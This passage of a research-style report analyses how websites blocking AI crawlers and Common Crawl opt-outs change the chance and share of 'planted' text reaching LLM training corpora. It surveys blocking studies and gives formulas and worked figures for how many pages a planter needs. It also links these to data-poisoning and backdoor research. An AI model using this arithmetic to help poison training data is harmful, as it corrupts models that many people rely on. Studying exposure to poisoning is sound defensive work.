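Planters who run their own sites would block crawlers only by accident. If the lock maker registers the new domain with Cloudflare and never checks the settings, the site may block the crawlers the maker wants to attract. The maker can fix this in a few minutes, but might not notice it until the site has been missing from Common Crawl for months. On a free blogging platform, the maker may be unable to fix it, because the platform controls the robots.txt file and the firewall.

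Text planted on someone else's site is subject to that site's crawler rules, even if the owner never finds the text. If the cycling forum blocks CCBot in June, a comment posted in July can't enter the archive through CCBot, but a comment that CCBot captured in May stays there. The block also keeps the forum's genuine discussions out of later snapshots.

Graf and colleagues estimate that a comment planted on a random page has a 0.13% chance of inclusion. This figure already accounts for refusals to CCBot, because all the pages in their sample came from a Common Crawl snapshot, so their sites must have let CCBot in. Lowering it further for sites that refuse CCBot would count those refusals twice. The figure doesn't account for refusals to GPTBot, because a site that admits CCBot may refuse GPTBot.

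Robots.txt files are public, so a planter can see which sites disallow a crawler and skip them. These refusals reduce the number of sites where planted text can work, but they don't make the planter waste attempts. Firewall blocks are harder to see from outside, so they are more likely to waste some of the planter's effort.

Crawlers that ignore robots.txt weaken this protection, but only for the companies that use the pages they collect. Suppose five crawlers each have an independent 10% chance of capturing a comment before a moderator deletes it. If the forum admits all five, the chance that at least one captures the comment is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. If the forum refuses them all in robots.txt and four obey, the chance falls to the fifth crawler's 10%. A planter trying to influence any model loses about three-quarters of the original chance of capture, and one targeting a model trained only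 on pages from the four obedient crawlers loses all of it.

To remove the remaining 10%, the forum has to identify the fifth crawler and block it at the server or CDN. That is easy if the crawler gives its name, as Bytespider does, but not if it is an unnamed program running headless Chrome. If that program's operator sells the pages to an AI developer, the comment could reach a training corpus despite the forum's refusal.

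## Which sites block AI crawlers, and what remains in the sample

Surveys of popular sites give different figures for how many block AI crawlers in robots.txt. One found that about one site in six blocks GPTBot, and another found that almost four in ten block AI crawlers in general. Newspapers block them far more often than most other sites do, so blocking affects the kind of text that crawlers can capture as well as the amount.

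### Why the surveys disagree

The lower figure comes from AnswerIndex's *Six days on, blocking barely moved and llms.txt is flat* (2026), which covers the top 10,000 sites in Tranco, a public popularity ranking. On 25 November, AnswerIndex could read the robots.txt files of 6,368 of them. It followed RFC 9309 and counted general bans as well as rules that name a crawler. It found that 16.8% of the sites blocked GPTBot and 17.8% blocked CCBot.

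AnswerIndex first published figures of 25.2% and 26.1%. It had counted another 715 sites as refusing every crawler because their servers answered its request for robots.txt with an error such as "forbidden". It removed those sites four days later, because the standard lets a crawler treat them as open. Removing them explains the whole drop. About 1,070 of the readable files refuse GPTBot, and adding 715 gives 1,785, or 25.2% of 7,083 sites.

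The correction is right for a count of written rules, but it may understate how many sites block GPTBot. A server that returns "forbidden" for robots.txt may return it for the site's pages too, or it may have rejected only AnswerIndex's unfamiliar program and would let GPTBot in. Depending on how common each case is, between 15.1% and 25.2% of the 7,083 sites block GPTBot, not counting sites that have readable robots.txt files but block it with a firewall.

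The higher figure is from Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, published in September 2026. Zyte, which sells web-scraping tools, examined 11,100 popular landing pages and found that 12.7% of the sites name at least one AI crawler in a Disallow rule and a further 27.2% ban all bots, for a total of 39.9%. The percentages are shares of all 11,100 sites, and the article doesn't explain how Zyte counted sites whose robots.txt was missing or unreadable.

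Zyte's figure of 27.2% for sites with a general ban is hard to reconcile with AnswerIndex's data. A general ban also blocks OAI-SearchBot unless the site makes an exception for it, yet only 6.7% of the files AnswerIndex read block OAI-SearchBot. If the two samples are similar, about three-quarters of the sites with a general ban would have to make that exception, but Zyte found explicit Allow rules for AI crawlers on only 1.8% of sites. Zyte may have counted some files as general bans when they block all bots from only a few paths. Timing is unlikely to explain the difference, since only 27 of 6,317 sites changed their treatment of any crawler in the six days between two AnswerIndex counts. Until Zyte's method is clearer, the 12.7% is safer to use than the 39.9%.

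A third survey, *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, uses the HTTP Archive's data from July 2025 and counts any rule that names GPTBot, including rules that allow it to crawl.

| Survey | Sites | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnswerIndex, corrected | 6,368 with a readable file | GPTBot refused by name or by a general ban | 16.8% |
| AnswerIndex, as first published | 7,083, including 715 that returned errors | the same, with errors counted as refusals | 25.2% |
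| Zyte | 11,100 | a Disallow rule naming GPTBot | 8.4% |
| Zyte | 11,100 | a Disallow rule naming any AI crawler | 12.7% |
| Zyte | 11,100 | the same, or a general ban | 39.9% |
| *AI Bots and Robots.txt* | top 1,000 | any rule naming GPTBot | almost 21% |

These samples all consist of popular sites. In the HTTP Archive's full set of 12.9 million sites, over 560,000 (about 4%) name each of the AI crawlers that appear most often. A percentage from the top 10,000 therefore can't be applied to the whole web, and still less to the pages in a Common Crawl snapshot.

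### Refusals that robots.txt doesn't show

HasData's *AI Crawler Block Index* requested the same sites from the same IP address, once as an ordinary Chrome browser and once under GPTBot's name. Publishers' sites served the browser 83.8% of the time and "GPTBot" 54.2% of the time. On a broader set of sites, the rates were much closer, at 72.3% and 67.8%. HasData found 115 sites that blocked "GPTBot" although their robots.txt didn't disallow it. As with Mohanadasan's tool, the requests didn't come from the real crawler's addresses, so some of these blocks may have targeted impostors rather than GPTBot itself.

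Common Crawl's stored error responses avoid that problem. In *Web Crawl Refusals*, Ansar, Sperotto and Holz (2025) searched the errors from the November and December 2023 snapshot for messages that explicitly refused access. They left out sites whose robots.txt already barred CCBot. About 800,000 sites, or 1.68% of those in the snapshot, had sent such a refusal. Roughly 80% of the sites that sent one refused every request.

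The hosting group Newfold Digital had a rule that blocked CCBot from more than half a million of its customers' sites, nearly two-thirds of the refusing sites. The 1.68% is a minimum because a server can refuse a crawler without returning a reason. It also dates from before Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default.

### Publishers refuse most

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) documented the first wave of refusals by auditing 14,000 sites behind C4 and two other corpora. Within a year, new robots.txt rules covered about 5% of the tokens in C4, but at least 28% of those from its most important and actively maintained sources. C4 was collected before these restrictions, but they affect corpora that developers build from later crawls.

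Refusals are still concentrated among news and publishing sites. In Zyte's sample, 64% of newspapers name an AI crawler in a Disallow rule, as do 49% of publishing sites and 33% of sports sites. The share is 2–3% in transport, logistics and utilities, and Zyte found no such rules among market research firms. These industries sell services and have little reason to protect their text.

Publishers also distinguish between crawlers. *Robots.txt as strategic intent*, by the consultancy FT Strategies, examined the robots.txt files of 70 large publishers on 14 July 2026. It found that 39 completely blocked GPTBot, while only 16 completely blocked OAI-SearchBot, which can send them readers. FT Strategies picked the 70 to show a range of practices, so 39 in 70 is not an estimate for the whole industry.

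Some publishers now list the crawlers they accept instead of the ones they refuse. In May 2026 Reuters and Time began refusing all AI bots by default, according to Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*. Time still admits about 70 bots, including some that keep its own website running. The magazine publisher People Inc. made the same change at the beginning of the year, and the number of user agents it blocks rose from about 2,100 to more than 30,000.

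A publisher that refuses crawlers by default doesn't have to know a new crawler's name to keep it out. But Reuters states its refusal in robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore. Alphonse Hardel, who runs Reuters' content licensing business, told Digiday that the file is partly meant to get companies to negotiate. Reuters already licenses content to Microsoft and Meta.

### Reputable sites and misinformation sites

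Blocking shrinks the archive, but it tilts what remains towards unreliable sites only if they refuse crawlers less often than newspapers do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites by looking for rules against 63 AI user agents. The reputable and misinformation labels came from Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources by hand.

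| Sites with a robots.txt file | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Close the whole site to at least one AI agent | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| AI agents named, on average | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Close the whole site to CCBot, May 2025 | 48.3% | 3.1% |
| Close the whole site to GPTBot, May 2025 | 52.5% | 4.8% |

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites opened quickly. In September 2023, a month after OpenAI announced GPTBot, 23% of the reputable sites blocked at least one AI agent, and by January 2024 half of them did. The share of misinformation sites doing so rose only from 4.6% in September 2023 to 9.2% in May 2025.

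Some sites also block AI crawlers at the server. When the researchers requested each home page under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites blocked the request. Under the name Anthropic-AI, an older Anthropic user agent, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. Many misinformation sites that look open in robots.txt therefore block at least one AI crawler at the server, and the robots.txt figures of 60% and 9% exaggerate the difference in what crawlers can reach. Few of these misinformation sites seem to block crawlers because of an AI policy. Of the 56 that blocked both names, only one also barred both in robots.txt, compared with 230 of the 486 reputable sites that blocked both. Some of the blocks may come from a hosting company's settings.

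Popularity may also explain part of the gap. Of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that the researchers could reach, four (29%) blocked an AI agent, three times the rate for all the misinformation sites in the group. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues argue that popularity alone can't explain the difference, but they base this on the ranks of sites that already block AI agents. Comparing blocking rates among sites of similar rank would be a better test.

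Unlike planted pages, most misinformation sites are written for human readers, but they are still a useful comparison for a planter's own site, which would block crawlers only by accident.

### The dispute with Common Crawl

Publishers have also gone to Common Crawl directly. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that 20 publishers, including CNN, NBC and USA Today, had opted out of the archive by the end of April. The News/Media Alliance, a US trade association, wrote to Common Crawl on their behalf. It demanded an end to unauthorised scraping and protocols to keep AI companies from using what the archive already holds, according to its *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*.

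In June a second trade body, Digital Content Next (DCN), sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter. Tobitt reports in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) that the letter told Common Crawl to stop collecting, keeping or sharing DCN members' protected content, and to remove what it had already stored. DCN argues that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", meaning that Common Crawl should have to ask first. DCN also accuses Common Crawl of telling some publishers that it was complying with their requests, then citing the cost of technical problems after long delays.

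Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, declined to comment on the letter. Skrenta had answered similar accusations in November 2025, after *The Atlantic* reported that material from the New York Times and Danish publishers was still available although Common Crawl had agreed to remove it. Skrenta denied lying to publishers or going behind paywalls, and said that Common Crawl responds promptly to requests but has never claimed that removal is "instantaneous or complete".

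The storage format is part of the difficulty. According to Search Engine Journal, Common Crawl says it can't edit an archive file after publication without breaking the file's integrity. It therefore leaves the publisher's addresses out of later crawls and makes the earlier captures inaccessible through its index and other public tools. The stored pages remain in files that anyone can download.

If Common Crawl has hidden a site's addresses, anyone counting captures through the index will miss pages that are still in the archive. Common Crawl publishes a list of sites that have opted out, so researchers can see where the index may be incomplete. The list includes more than 900 news sites under the News/Media Alliance's entry, and it also includes the BBC. Common Crawl may have dropped the BBC's addresses before CCBot read the site's robots.txt, so the near-absence of bbc.com from the July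 2026 snapshot is weaker evidence that CCBot obeys the file.

### How refusals change the share of planted pages

Suppose a snapshot has N ordinary pages and m planted ones, so that the planted share is s = m / (N + m). A fraction b of the ordinary pages then leaves and all the planted pages stay. The new share is

s′ = m / ((1 − b)N + m)

and dividing the new share by the old one gives

s′ / s = 1 / (1 − b(1 − s))

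When s is tiny, this is almost exactly 1/(1 − b).

Suppose a snapshot has 1,000 pages about bicycle locks, ten of them from the lock maker. If 17.8% of the other 990 drop out, 814 remain, and the maker's share rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. The table shows how much the share grows at several of the rates above. Most of these rates are shares of sites, but the formula needs a share of pages, so the results only illustrate the range.

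| Fraction that leaves (b) | Where the rate comes from | Planted share grows by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | sites whose servers refused CCBot in late 2023 | 1.02 |
| 5% | C4 tokens under new restrictions by 2024 | 1.05 |
| 17.8% | popular sites that refuse CCBot, November 2026 | 1.22 |
| 39.9% | Zyte's combined figure | 1.66 |
| 48.3% | reputable news sites that refuse CCBot, May 2025 | 1.93 |

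Even in the last row, the share doesn't quite double, and the lock maker still has only ten pages in the archive. A larger share of a smaller archive would make little difference to a backdoor like the one Souly and colleagues tested, because its success depends on the number of poisoned documents. The larger share matters more for aims that depend on it, such as the general damage to a model that Halder and colleagues studied.

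The number of planted pages captured can rise if the crawler replaces the pages it has lost. Suppose CCBot always captures the same total number of pages, chosen at random from a pool of candidates. If a fraction b of the pool leaves, each remaining page's chance of capture rises from p to p/(1 − b), up to a maximum of 1. For example, if a fifth of the pool leaves, a 4% chance becomes 5%. A planter with 10,000 pages would then get 500 captures on average instead of 400, and would need 5,000 pages instead of 6,250 to average 250 captures.

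The two effects shouldn't be multiplied together. The planter has 400 pages in an archive four-fifths the original size without replacement, or 500 pages in an archive of the original size with it. The planter's share grows by a factor of 1.25 in both cases, so replacement increases the number of planted pages but not their share.

### Does the crawler replace what it loses?

Common Crawl has no strictly fixed quota of pages per snapshot. It announced totals between 2.55 and 3.45 billion pages for three snapshots in 2022, and the October 2026 snapshot has 2.16 billion. Common Crawl attributes such variation to the number of available seeds, its schedule for revisiting pages, and operating problems. Within 2026, though, the total has stayed almost level while the number of hosts fell, as one would expect if the project aims for a rough target.

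Common Crawl ranks candidates by score, so any empty places would go first to pages that had only just missed the fetch list. A lock page far below the threshold would gain nothing. CCBot reads a site's robots.txt only during the crawl, after Common Crawl has drawn up the list, so a page on a site that has newly blocked CCBot can use up a place that no other page gets that month. Nagel's scoring formula penalises addresses that turned out to be missing, but it is unclear from his published account whether it also penalises refusals.

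So the random model probably gives too high an estimate for an obscure new site. It may be more accurate for a site like Pravda's English one, which CCBot already crawls heavily and which has far more pages than CCBot takes. But the domain budget could be the limit there, and losing pages from other sites wouldn't raise it.

### Do planted pages stay while ordinary pages leave?

For pages on a planter's own site, this is a safe assumption. For comments it fails, because a comment leaves with the page it is on. If a fraction c of planted pages leaves as well, a small planted share changes by a factor of about

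(1 − c) / (1 − b)

If c equals b, the share doesn't change. It could fall for a planter who comments mainly on news articles, since news sites block AI crawlers more often than other sites do.

The same formula can be applied to misinformation sites. Because 48.3% of reputable sites and 3.1% of misinformation sites block CCBot, the factor is 0.969 / 0.517, or about 1.9. If 5% of captured news pages came from misinformation sites before the blocking, and every site had the same number of pages, that share would rise to 9%. The 5% is invented, and real sites differ enormously in size, but the calculation shows that the effect within one subject can be much larger than in the archive as a whole.

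Counting pages instead of sites could raise or lower the result. Sites that block CCBot tend to be popular, and popular sites often have many pages. But CCBot never took all of those pages, and Common Crawl notes that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its archive. When a newspaper site blocks CCBot, the archive loses only the pages that CCBot would have taken within its limits.

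### What developers can put back

A developer can license text that its crawler may not fetch. FT Strategies found that the Associated Press, which has an agreement with OpenAI, bars GPTBot in robots.txt, and points out that publishers can deliver content through a feed, an API or an archive. Licences like this can reduce b for one company's corpus, but not for a corpus built only from Common Crawl. The size of the reduction can't be calculated, because it is rarely public how much text the licences cover or whether they allow pretraining.

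Blocking has less effect on a corpus that also includes older snapshots. The 2024 version of FineWeb used 96 snapshots. If its builders added twelve new ones, each missing a fifth of its ordinary pages, the loss would equal 2.4 snapshots out of 108, or 2.2%. The planted share of the whole corpus would be only about 1.02 times what it would have been without the refusals. Older snapshots help less with recent events and new products, such as the lock, which they don't cover.

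Filtering removes a lot of poor text, but it could still make the effect of refusals larger if the filters prefer well-edited prose and the refusing sites publish more of it. In an invented snapshot of 1,000 pages, 100 come from sites that later refuse CCBot. The filters keep half of those 100 and a tenth of the other 900, so the corpus gets 50 + 90 = 140 pages before the refusals and 90 after. The snapshot loses 10% of its pages, but the corpus loses 36%. The share of any planted text that survives the filters grows by a factor of 1.56, compared with 1.11 without filtering. The difference between 5% of all C4 tokens and 28% of those from its best-maintained sources also suggests that filtering could have this effect.

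### Have the snapshots changed?

English pages made up 46.6% of the archive in 2022 and about 41% in mid-2026, according to Burns. The number of English pages per snapshot fell proportionally more, from between 1.2 and 1.6 billion to about 0.9 billion, because the snapshots also shrank. But the number of pages in other languages fell too, so English sites blocking crawlers is at most one of several causes.

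One possible cause is the Web Languages initiative, through which Common Crawl has added more than 4,700 addresses in other languages to its seed crawl. That is tiny compared with two billion pages, but each address can lead CCBot to many others.

English's share of the web itself has also fallen. W3Techs' *Historical yearly trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 63.6% of websites in January 2022 and 49.4% in January 2026. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, attributes part of that fall to a change in W3Techs' sample in 2022, from a list of ten million sites to one of a million. Starting from January 2023 avoids most of the problem and still gives a fall from 57.7% to 49.4%. W3Techs counts sites and Common Crawl counts pages, so the two series can't be subtracted from each other, but English declined in both, so blocking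 isn't needed to explain the fall in Common Crawl.

The pattern is similar for top-level domains, the endings of web addresses. The table uses Common Crawl's yearly percentages, and the 2026 figures cover only the first months of the year.

| Ending | 2018 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 50.1% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 46.5% | 43.7% | 41.9% |
| .edu | 0.75% | 1.28% | 1.49% | 1.31% | 1.14% | 0.87% |
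| .uk | 2.22% | 2.38% | 1.75% | 0.77% | 2.09% | 2.02% |
| .au | 0.78% | 1.05% | 0.80% | 0.41% | 1.05% | 0.90% |
| .br | 0.99% | 1.40% | 1.05% | 0.49% | 1.41% | 1.72% |

The share of .edu pages has fallen by 42% since 2022, but it was even lower in 2018, when no one was blocking GPTBot, so the recent fall may not be because universities are closing their sites to AI. The .com share also fell before anyone blocked GPTBot, from 73% in 2015 to 50% by 2018.

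A mistake at Common Crawl caused the dip in British, Australian and Brazilian pages, though the dip coincided with the arrival of GPTBot and the first wave of refusals in 2023. Someone had added co.uk, com.au, com.br and twenty other endings to the crawler's exclusion list in September 2022, and nobody fixed it until October 2023, according to Common Crawl's *Some 2–Level CCTLDs Excluded*. All three shares recovered once the list was corrected, even though refusals were still spreading.

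Evidence about topics is harder to get because Common Crawl's statistics don't sort pages by subject. Pew Research Center took 10,000 English pages at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. A researcher could label those pages by topic and check whether the share of news has fallen. Pew warns that sites with paywalls or logins are probably underrepresented, but that would matter less for a trend unless more news sites had put up paywalls over that period.

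Even a fall in news would not prove that refusals caused it. To test whether they did, a researcher could use the robots.txt files in Common Crawl's archive to date each site's ban on CCBot, then compare the site's captures before and after the ban with those of similar sites that did not ban it. For publishers whose addresses Common Crawl has hidden from the index, the researcher would have to use the archive files directly. The comparison would also give b in pages, which none of the surveys measures.
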